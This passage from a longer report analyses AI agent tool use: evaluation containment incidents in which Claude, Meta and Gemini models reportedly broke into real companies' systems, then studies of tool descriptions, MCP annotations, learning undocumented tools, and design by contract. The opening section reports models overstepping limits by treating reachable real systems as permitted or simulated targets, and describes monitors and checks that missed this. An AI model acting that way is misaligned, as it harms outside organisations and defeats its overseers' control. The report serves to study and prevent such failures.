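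Irregular normally checked whether an invented company name belonged to a real company or website. In Opus 4.7's scenario, the name matched a little-known domain that the check had missed. Irregular pointed out that even a correct check can go out of date, because people constantly register new domains.

### A fault in the environment or in the models

The simplest explanation is that Claude was told something false and believed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the cause in roughly this way. A test environment is supposed to look real, so a realistic target does not prove that the network is open. If the prompt rules out internet access, a model can reasonably infer that anything it can reach is part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether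 a model acts as its developers intend).

But the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models saw much evidence against what they had been told. Mythos 5 came close to noticing. Early on, it reasoned that publishing its code on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A model's training data ends before its release, so a correct date can look fake to it.

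Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the run's tool calls, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of them real. During the run itself, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% as real. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not read that the network was closed.

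In a second experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the code, adding stronger signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with publishing in about 45% of replays, roughly the same share as without those signs. It gave up on publishing only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

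After its target shut down, the research model spent about 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Some evidence supported this, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model had judged 31% that way during the run. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

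When asked during replays, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of those it only read. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had. It had noticed that part of its briefing was false, but still inferred that anything it could reach was a permitted target.

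In September, Anthropic changed its judgment and called the behavior misaligned. It named two faults, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It considered Mythos 5's conduct the most worrying, but found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic also partly blamed its own training of Mythos 5. It had trained one version with early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and another without them, and it now calls releasing the second version a mistake.

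The revised judgment is better supported than the first. An isolated network would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic still believes, but the false prompt cannot explain why Mythos 5 continued in replays just after writing that the target might be real.

Newer models do better, but how much better is uncertain. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly said that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after a separate incident in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the institute and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models had improved through training or through awareness of being tested.

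### The same supplier at Meta and Google

On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular called this the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues were responsible.

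So the open connection, at least, was a shared cause. The connection must have been open in several scenarios, because Anthropic found that its first three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, the one with the unlucky company name, which cannot be the whole explanation.

One faulty component reached Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the incidents at the three companies are not independent evidence of how often tests fail to contain models. They do show that the behavior was not limited to Claude. Irregular says it occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This low rate does not prove that the models showed restraint, because a model needed none if it found the flag early or never came across the open route.

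Google said that Gemini had stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that Google did not consider the behavior misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In July, Anthropic had been similarly reassured when its research model stopped on its own. But when Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Gemini may stop more reliably, but observing one stop per run is not enough to establish that.

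### What a check before each run would test

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment's only outside connection is to the model. A thorough check would have several steps:

1. From the machine where the agent starts, a script tries to reach a few harmless outside addresses. Every attempt should fail.
2. The script does the same from each machine that the agent might take over.
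3. Somebody looks up every invented name again, in case it now belongs to a real organization.
4. Somebody confirms that the target is running and that the flag can be found.

If any step fails, the run does not start. The first step would have caught the Opus 4.7 incident, because the agent's own environment had direct internet access. It could have missed the incidents with the research model and the Opus 4.6 version, which both reached the internet through other machines in the exercise. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the task, so the second step might also have missed this route unless the script tried those credentials.

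A check at the start also misses anything that changes later. The research model's target would have passed the check, but it shut down a day into the run. The check would also miss a flaw that nobody knows about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through such a flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To look for unknown flaws, Anthropic wants testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Some tests need the internet. The UK institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to it, so the limits on the model in that test had to come from something other than the network.

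For these reasons, Anthropic has added a monitor that works during the run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that this kind of monitor reliably catches the behavior seen in the incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

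Irregular disabled the affected test and says it has fixed the known problems. It plans to record each test's assumptions with its customers and to recheck names before every run. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Meta said in August that it was still investigating.

Anthropic also now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access", and to list the allowed targets and actions. If the network turns out to be open, the old sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while the new one still applies.

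The wording alone will not restrain a model. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into replays of Mythos 5's run, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Those replays began after the model had gone astray, so an instruction given at the outset may work better. But the original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, and an initial instruction may not keep working for that long.

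## What tool descriptions leave out: a study of 856 tools

Much of what an agent knows about an unfamiliar tool comes from a few lines by the tool's developer. To measure how much those lines omit, Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers used in earlier studies. Organizations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintained 23 of the servers, and open-source developers maintained the other 80.

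### How the study graded descriptions

The researchers took six recurring recommendations from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts and papers. Three language models from different companies (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) scored every description from 1 to 5 on each recommendation. An average below 3 counted as a defect. For example, the models gave the description of an Airbnb search tool 3, 2 and 3 for how clearly it stated the tool's purpose, an average of about 2.7, so the study recorded an unclear purpose.

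| Component | What the models looked for | Agreement | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | 0.82 | 56.0% |
| Guidance | When and how to use it | 0.85 | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Constraints, and cases where it fails | 0.84 | 89.8% |
| Parameters | What each input means | 0.90 | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences | 0.76 | 79.1% |
| Examples | Samples of correct use | 0.62 | 77.9% |

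Agreement here means the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the three models always gave the same score. Values from 0.75 to 0.9 usually count as good.

All but 25 of the 856 tools (97.1%) had at least one defect in their descriptions. Descriptions from official servers were no better than the others. The full description of PayPal's tool for creating invoices was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another sample, in which about 65% of descriptions covered only the tool's basic function.

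The rubric is strict, since some simple tools need neither an example nor four sentences. But few more tools would pass if it were relaxed. Without the requirement for examples, 26 would pass instead of 25. If only purpose, guidance and limitations counted, 64 would.

The figure for limitations comes closest to a count of unstated preconditions, but it isn't one, because a tool with no hidden limits would get the same low score as a tool whose developer forgot to mention them. Only two of the 15 sources recommended describing limits, so developers had little prompting to think of them.

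A more serious weakness is that the models graded the text without running the tools. They could check whether a description mentioned a limit, but not whether the limit was real or the most important one. Agreement among the models doesn't solve this, because all three can give a 5 to a clear, confident description that is false.

### A date range that contains no days

The study's finance assistant stopped fetching years of unneeded prices once the tool's description named the start and end dates and gave their format. The researchers then learned, by running the tool themselves, that callers need to know more than this.

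They first asked for Salesforce's share price from November 1 to December 2, 2020, and got a list of prices. Then they asked for December 2 alone by entering it as both the start and the end. The tool returned nothing, although the stock traded that day. The guidance they later added to the description explains why: the end date should be a day later than expected, because the tool stops at the previous day's closing price. As a contract, this would be:

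{start < end, with a trading day in between or on the start date} get prices {one price for each trading day d where start ≤ d < end}

When both dates are December 2, no day can satisfy the condition on the right. To get the price for December 2, the caller has to enter December 2 and December 3.

The empty reply at least gives an agent a reason to look for a mistake. The longer request, which the researchers had recorded as their example of success, is riskier because by the same rule its list would have ended on December 1. An agent using that list to calculate the change up to December 2 would get a wrong answer and no error message.

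### What fuller descriptions did for agents

To find out whether better descriptions help, the researchers used MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, map navigation and web search. Programs check the results. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the descriptions of the benchmark's tools to cover the missing components. To keep it from inventing limitations and examples, the researchers ran the tools on requests that should work and others that should fail, and gave it the logs. Four other models then attempted the tasks.

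| Model | Tasks completed, before and after | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.24 → 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.78 → 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.33 → 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.46 → 6.97 |

Across the four models, the median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Each median is the midpoint between the two middle values, so neither describes any one model well.

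For the first three models, the "before" numbers came from the benchmark's original authors. The researchers did not repeat those runs because of the cost, so some of the change could come from differences in setup, such as the different web search tool they had to use. GLM-4.5 could not run one of the six areas with the new descriptions, so its two success rates don't cover the same tasks.

Qwen3-Next was the only model the researchers ran on the tasks with both the old and the new descriptions. It completed 36 tasks with the old ones and 49 with the new. If the descriptions made no difference, a change that large would occur about 2% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that fuller descriptions help. Qwen3-Next's new descriptions were shorter than those for the other models, covering only purpose, guidance and limitations, because it could hold less text.

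The effect of fuller descriptions on the number of steps is less certain, because two of the paper's results seem to conflict. Qwen3-Next needed fewer steps on average, which suggests that fuller descriptions need not slow an agent down, but 74% of its tasks took more steps than before. Both could be true only if the remaining tasks became more than 12 steps shorter on average, which is hard to believe when the original average was under 10.

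The evidence of harm is also weak. Four models and six areas made 24 combinations. Success rose in 13, fell in four (the study's 16.67%), and stayed the same or could not be measured in seven. Three of the four declines were a single task each. The fourth was GLM-4.5 on web search, which fell from 15 of 55 tasks to 10 after the search tool changed. Some of the gains were just as small, but all four models improved on finance, by 15 to 32.5 percentage points.

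On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 40% with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full new ones, and 67.5% with only purpose and guidance. The rule about end dates may be part of the reason. The researchers found it under guidance in the price tool's description. Under limitations, the rewriting model had added that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which doesn't tell an agent what to do. The gap between 57.5% and 67.5% is only four tasks, and the researchers picked the best of six combinations, so it could be luck. Still, it makes sense that an exact rule would help an agent more than a vague warning.

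All four models date from 2025, and each completed less than 30% of the tasks. A stronger agent might work out the date rule from one empty reply and gain less from a description that states it. It might also make better use of a long description.

The tasks also reward agents for finishing, so they don't measure whether better descriptions prevent damage. Railway's warning that wiping a volume deletes all backups was not in the description of the delete operation. Even if it had been, the PocketOS agent might have thought the backups were safe to lose, because it apparently believed that the volume held only test data. An instruction to check the volume's environment before deleting it would have been more useful. A description written in advance can't state whether a condition holds for a particular call, but it can explain how to check.

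### Wrong descriptions and reported bugs

Some descriptions are wrong, which may be worse than being incomplete, because an agent that notices a gap can investigate or ask, but a wrong description gives it no reason to do either. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers for 18 kinds of defects in four groups: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. Accuracy here means that the description matches the tool's code, which Hasan's team did not check. Two common defects were a wrong meaning for a parameter, found in 3,449 servers (32%), and a missing description of what a tool returns, found in 3,093 (29%).

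Wang and colleagues also altered descriptions to test how the changes affected which tools language models chose. Defects in functionality and accuracy had the largest effects, changing selection by 11.6% and 8.8%. When several servers offered the same function, the one whose description met the study's standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

That gives developers a good reason to improve their descriptions, though not necessarily to disclose a tool's limits. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a description can drastically increase how often models use a tool instead of its competitors. A developer could therefore get a tool called more often just by rewording its description, without making it any more likely to work correctly.

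Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, gathered 3,282 bug reports from 279 projects that provide MCP servers and found that 407 (12%) concerned MCP itself. They sorted these 407 into five categories of fault, and people who work with MCP confirmed in a survey that all five occur in practice. Much of the paper's advice concerns checks in code, such as validating a tool's responses and testing how the tool behaves at the boundary between systems.

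Taraghi and colleagues counted only reported faults in the servers' own code. A user whose agent downloads years of unnecessary prices may never realize that a description caused this, and so may not report it. The studies of descriptions count defects in the text but don't trace them to failures in use. This research therefore doesn't show how many of agents' mistakes come from missing or false descriptions.

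### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

An MCP tool definition can include annotations, which are simple labels that a client program can act on without interpreting a description. Four of them concern the tool's behavior.

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they destroy something? | Yes |
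| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

A client might run a tool labeled read-only without asking, show a warning before running one labeled destructive, and automatically retry one labeled safe to repeat. The defaults for missing labels are cautious, so in principle a forgotten label leads only to an unnecessary question. But according to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), many servers have no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Shi and colleagues found labels on only 325 of 1,856 tools (18%). A client that applied the defaults strictly would ask about most of those tools, including harmless ones. Its users might soon approve everything out of habit, like the Therac-25 operator who was used to harmless interruptions.

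A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so the specification tells clients not to rely on labels from servers they don't trust. When the project was considering the labels, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling the labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the same post, most clients trust a server because someone installed it.

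Even an accurate label describes a tool in general, not a particular use of it. A tool that runs any command the agent types has the same labels whether the agent is listing a folder or running `terraform destroy`. In the PocketOS case, a label would have made no difference, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway's API. A tool's risk can also depend on the other tools available. Searching a user's email is fairly safe by itself, but much less safe if the agent can also send data elsewhere and reads messages from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions.

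Model Context Protocol therefore advises developers to put firm guarantees in network controls, sandboxes or the system that grants permissions. It distinguishes a hint, which is useful even if some servers get it wrong, from a contract, which has to be true. It also lists a draft proposal for checks before a call and an open question about labels that change from call to call. With such a label, a server could mark deleting a production volume as more dangerous than deleting a test volume.

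### A draft profile for web APIs

Developers often generate MCP tools automatically from a web API's machine-readable description, so anything missing from that description is also missing from the tool. *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) offers a checklist for the API itself. Gaikwad, its sole author, submitted the draft in June to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it, and it expires on January 1, 2027.

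Some of the advice is about wording. In Gaikwad's example, an operation called updateUser, with the summary "Updates a user", is renamed updateUserEmailAddress. Its new description includes an instruction to use another operation for other changes and a note that the user will receive a verification email. If an operation works only when a resource is in a certain state, Gaikwad says the description should list the possible states and how to move between them.

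Gaikwad's main recommendation is to rely less on prose and more on data that an agent can act on, because models follow sentences like "call this carefully" inconsistently. An error message, for example, would include a field showing whether retrying makes sense.

Retries are an example of how this can remove a precondition. Suppose an agent calls an API to create a task, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the task exists, and a second request might create a duplicate. Under Gaikwad's profile, the agent attaches a unique key to the request and reuses it when retrying. The server recognizes the key and returns the first result without creating another task. This works only while the server stores the key, so Gaikwad asks developers to document how long it does.

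For operations with large or irreversible effects, Gaikwad recommends a dry run. In one example, an agent asks to archive a project and adds the header "X-Dry-Run: true" to its request. The server replies that archiving would close 14 tasks and notify six people, and that it is reversible. The agent then resends the request without the header to archive the project. The dry-run reply is much more informative than a general warning because it describes the effects of this particular call.

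The dry run has its own preconditions. As with Terraform, nothing relevant can change between the preview and the real request. The server must also support the header, and web servers normally ignore headers they don't recognize. An agent that learned to use X-Dry-Run with one API and tried it on another could accidentally archive a project while trying to preview the change. A separate preview operation would be safer, because a server without it would return an error.

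Gaikwad does not report testing whether APIs that follow the whole checklist cause fewer failures. The advice to include a real example has little support from Hasan and colleagues, who found no significant loss when they removed examples. Good descriptions are also hard to keep short. The draft describes its own sample tool as "Create a task in a project.", which is close to a mistake the draft warns against. Gaikwad explains that the sample is abbreviated and that a full version should mention that the assignee gets a notification.

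Gaikwad also recommends running an agent against the API to see where it chooses the wrong operation or argument, because these mistakes are hard to predict from the text. Hasan's team ran the price tool and found that it returns nothing for a one-day range. An agent can likewise improve a tool's documentation by trying the tool.

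## Learning a tool's requirements by trying it: OpaqueToolsBench

An agent that gets an empty reply from a share-price tool can change the dates and try again. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents can learn about undocumented tools this way. They call such tools opaque and distinguish two causes. With documentation opacity, the tool behaves regularly enough to describe, but its description is missing or wrong. With intrinsic opacity, the tool's behavior is too complex for anyone, even its maker, to describe fully. For example, a search engine takes a simple string of text, but nobody could document how it will rank the results for every query.

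### Three sets of undocumented tools

The function-calling environment has 150 simple requests, such as computing the area of a polygon. Hallinan and colleagues replaced each function's name with a label like "function_1" and removed its documentation. In easier versions, they kept either the function's description or its parameter names.

In the chess environment, the agent doesn't choose moves. On each turn, it picks an engine, which chooses the move. One version offers three engines with Elo ratings (the usual measure of chess strength) of 1200, 1800 and 2400, so the best choice is always the strongest. The other version offers specialists for the opening, middlegame, endgame and late endgame. Each plays at 2400 strength in its own phase and makes random legal moves the rest of the time. The opening specialist's contract would be:

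{at least 26 pieces remain, not counting kings} opening specialist {a move of 2400 strength}

If the condition is false, the agent still gets a legal move and no error message.

The search environment has 830 hard questions and nine search tools, each covering a different, undisclosed part of a document collection. A second version adds a tool that searches the whole collection.

### How ToolObserver writes documentation

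Hallinan and colleagues' own method, ToolObserver, uses one language model as the agent and another as an editor that rewrites the tools' descriptions. The tools for chess and search stay the same from task to task, so the agent can practice on a training set of 200 chess positions or 83 questions:

1. Explore: The agent attempts every training task with the current descriptions, which may be blank at first. ToolObserver records its reasoning, its calls and their results.
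2. Reflect: The editor reads these records in batches of ten, together with the correct answers or a score. It looks for links between how the agent used a tool and how the task turned out, then drafts new descriptions for each batch.
3. Merge: The editor compares the drafts from all the batches, keeps the patterns that recur and drops those that appear only once or twice.
4. Repeat: The agent starts again with the merged descriptions, for up to three rounds.

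Each function-calling request comes with unfamiliar tools, so there is no training set. The agent attempts a request, the editor revises the tool descriptions using only the outputs and error messages, and the agent tries the same request again. This continues until the editor makes no changes or ten rounds have passed. This version doesn't use the correct answer, so it is closer to ordinary work, but it can only be used where repeating a request does no harm.

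The main competing method, *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tries each tool by itself before any task begins. A model calls the tool with various arguments, reads the errors and adjusts until some calls work. For each successful call, it then writes a question that the call would answer, and the method uses these examples to test new versions of the documentation. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with half of the parameter descriptions removed, the method raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy on function calls from 77.8% to 87.3%. But trying each tool alone can miss conditions that depend on what another tool did earlier.

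### What GPT-5 learned

When the functions had only meaningless names, GPT-5 completed 80% of the requests with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt. Play2Prompt also used about 7.5 times as many tokens for exploration, because it tested hundreds of tools that were mostly irrelevant to the request. When GPT-5 had descriptions but no information about parameters, it initially completed none of the requests because it kept calling functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised the completion rate to 86%, compared with 95% for full documentation.

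Chess and search were harder. The table shows how often GPT-5 chose the best engine in chess and how often it answered correctly in search.

| Environment | No useful documentation | ToolObserver | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, three strengths | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Chess, four specialists | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Search, nine tools | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Search, nine tools and a general one | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

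With nine search tools, ToolObserver closed most of the gap. With the general tool added, the gain was about two questions out of 747.

An agent choosing at random among the three chess engines would pick the best one 33% of the time, so the result is worse than it looks. Hallinan and colleagues point out that counting only the best engine as correct is strict, since the 1800 engine is often good enough to beat a weak opponent. GPT-5's Elo rating did rise with ToolObserver, from 1572 to 1756, but it reached 2341 with full documentation, so ToolObserver made up about a quarter of the difference.

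### Why function calls taught more than chess moves

A function call with a missing argument usually fails immediately, and in Python the error message normally names the argument. A successful call returns a value, such as an area, that suggests what the function is for. The agent can therefore connect each result to the call that produced it.

The chess engines accept every position and always return a legal move. ToolObserver scored the board after ten moves, which several engines could have made, so the editor had to work out which engine was responsible for the score. Its final descriptions presented differences in strength as differences in style. They called the weakest engine "Best when you want a decisive, forcing solution" and the strongest "Best for stabilization and neutralization". An agent that believed this would have no reason to use the strongest engine every time. The editor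 may have written them this way partly because it was instructed to give each tool's best uses and not to name other tools in the final descriptions.

The four specialists gave clearer evidence, probably because random moves often lose pieces, and GPT-5 improved more. But ToolObserver got the opening specialist's precondition backward, even though it had scores to learn from. Its final description recommended that specialist for simplified positions, "especially endgames", where it plays at random.

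GPT-5 is now an old model, and some newer models learn much better by trial and error. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested models on a puzzle box whose lid is locked by a chain of bolts. GPT-6 Astra opened the box about as often when a cover hid how the bolts blocked one another (96.4%) as it did without the cover (94.4%). The cover reduced Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 94.4% to 36.8%. In about half of its failures, it pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

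Working out the cause of a failure remains difficult. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) disguised the names, parameters and outputs of 28 tools. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash still completed every series of five tasks. When 15% of calls timed out at random, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed every series, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 85%. But when some tools also swapped names between tasks and some tasks had a time limit, the three models completed between 0% and 25%. In that setting, an attempt could fail because of a random timeout or because a tool had changed.

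An agent can also draw too broad a conclusion from one failure. In a game described in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 failed to fuse two gems, concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", and stopped testing. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) has a model diagnose each failure before changing a tool's documentation, since the documentation may not be the cause. However, the model sees the correct answer, which an agent doing a real task would not have.

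### Trying a tool that deletes things

An agent can safely learn a precondition by trial and error only if it can notice that something went wrong, trace the problem to the condition that was false, and repair the effects.

An older benchmark, *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), met all three requirements. It has 34 tools, many of which imitate a phone's functions. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a text message while cellular service is off. The call fails with a connection error, so the agent turns the service on and sends the message again. In a harder scenario, low battery mode prevents the agent from turning on cellular service, so it has to resolve two errors before it can send the message. The failed calls do no harm because they don't send anything.

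GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on these hidden dependencies than smaller models from the same companies. The larger models tended to make several calls at once, even when one call depended on another. The errors contained the information they needed, so this was a weakness in planning.

Those errors exist because Lu and colleagues had written runtime checks, so trial revealed only what the tools' developers already knew.

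Suppose an agent tries to learn the preconditions of the invented command delete_folder in the same way. One precondition is that either a copy of the folder's contents exists or nobody needs them.

- The violation is not visible. The command reports success whether the folder held temporary files or the only copy of a company's accounts, just as Railway's volumeDelete did for PocketOS.
- It is hard to attribute. An accountant may discover the loss a week later, after the agent's session has ended. Even if the agent hears about it, the cause could be a wrong name, a wrong directory or a missing backup.
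- It may not be reversible. The agent learns that the files mattered only after they are gone.

Practicing on harmless folders doesn't solve the problem, because 100 successful deletions of temporary files would show the agent only that the command works when the path exists. Similarly, Ariane 4's flights couldn't reveal a failure that occurs only at speeds Ariane 4 never reached.

These exploration methods would be dangerous with destructive tools, such as a deletion command. Hallinan and colleagues' instructions for function calling require the agent to call a tool and advise that "It is better to experiment than to fail to respond." That is reasonable for a tool that calculates areas. Play2Prompt keeps trying until its calls succeed, which for a deletion command means until it has deleted something. It would be safer to infer the preconditions of such tools from existing records of use,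 as *Contract2Tool* (2026) proposes.

### Practicing on a copy

A sandbox copy can make a deletion reversible and some of its effects visible. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026) describes a file system that gives an agent a separate branch of its files. The agent can delete a folder in the branch, run the project's tests, and discard the branch if they fail. The original files don't change unless the agent commits the result. The agent could learn this way that a program needs the folder, but only if a test uses it.

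*Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies a similar idea to each command. Its system, CAPER, saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment for running programs), runs the command there and reports the effects to an approver. If the approver agrees, the result stays in the container. The command runs only once, so nothing can change between a preview and the real run.

CAPER cannot undo effects outside the container, so it disables the network. It still reports any attempted connection, along with the files the program read beforehand. In the PocketOS case, such a report could have shown a program reading a token from an unrelated file and then trying to contact Railway, but it would not have shown that the volume held production data.

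Testing in a copy works best for conditions that depend on the files and programs inside it. It can reveal that a relative path points to the wrong directory, but not that a colleague still wants the contents or that the user never authorized the deletion. The copy must also be separate from real systems. The Claude models that broke into real companies believed they were practicing in a simulation.

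*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found in small experiments that restoring a snapshot after a real action is riskier than discarding a copy. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then someone else changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved file brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved changes in separate paragraphs, but the merge program had to stop when the edits overlapped.

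Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for an exact undo. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS did not meet the second requirement, because only Railway's staff could restore its data.

If a safe copy is available, the agent could explore it before starting its task, though careless exploration can hurt its performance. In *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), various models explored simulated environments for up to 100 steps and took notes, which a small model, Qwen3-4B, then used to attempt tasks there. Claude Opus 4.5's notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2 points, probably because it had explored much less of each environment.

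### Checking and asking before acting

An agent can look up many conditions with calls that change nothing, so it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to cancel a flight and get a window seat on the next one. The agent should first check that such a seat exists. Some models canceled the flight, found no suitable alternative and then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

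Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those they should refuse or ask about. They were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only involved getting information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

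These tests predate the newest models, which may do better. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in a tool's output, so more exploration would not have helped them.

Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask on about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. But a clear instruction can lead to a call with an unmet precondition, and an agent that is confidently wrong about a folder has no reason to ask about it.

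*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) therefore proposes a checkpoint before the call. It would block the call if the request is incomplete, a necessary fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The agent would then have to ask, check or hand over the task. For delete_folder, the agent might have to show who owns the folder and where the backup is before running the command.

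## Contracts and types: what an interface can state and check

A checkpoint like the one in *Designing for Doubt* blocks a call until someone supplies certain facts. Programmers can also build such requirements into a component's interface, using contracts or types. A contract states conditions that a program can test. A type determines which values and operations the compiler will accept.

### Design by contract

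Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared calling a routine (a named piece of a program) with hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg, with no dimension over 2 meters, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kg, the courier owes nothing. If the customer meets every listed condition, the courier can't add another, which Meyer called the No Hidden Clauses rule.

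In Eiffel, the programmer writes the precondition after the word "require" and the postcondition after "ensure". A routine for a bank account might look like this:

```
deposit (sum: INTEGER)
   require  sum >= 0
   do       ...
   ensure   balance = old balance + sum
```

The account can also have an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every call from outside. For example, the balance must match the recorded deposits.

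The caller is at fault if it calls deposit with −50, and the routine is at fault if a valid call produces the wrong balance. Meyer therefore wanted each condition to be one party's responsibility. A routine should not test its own precondition, because redundant tests add code where errors can occur. The caller has to guarantee the condition but doesn't always have to test it. For instance, a caller that passes a sum of two squares to a routine requiring a nonnegative number doesn't need a test, because the sum can't be negative.

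Eiffel can also check the clauses at run time, and it checks preconditions by default. Developers often reduce or turn off these checks in releases, since a correct program would never fail them.

The Eiffel tutorial adds two qualifications that matter for agents. First, a contract must be in good faith, so callers need access to everything the precondition mentions. A deletion tool that requires a backup should therefore let the agent check whether one exists. Second, contracts govern relations between pieces of software, while input from people needs ordinary tests that always run. An agent's arguments are more like a person's input, because a language model writes them anew for each call. Tools for agents should therefore keep their checks on, even though a bad call is the agent's fault.

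Meyer also noted that a precondition check can become outdated when several programs run at once. A caller may check that a queue has room, but another program can fill it before the caller adds an item. Terraform's dry runs have the same weakness, since the infrastructure can change before the real run.

### Replacing one component with another

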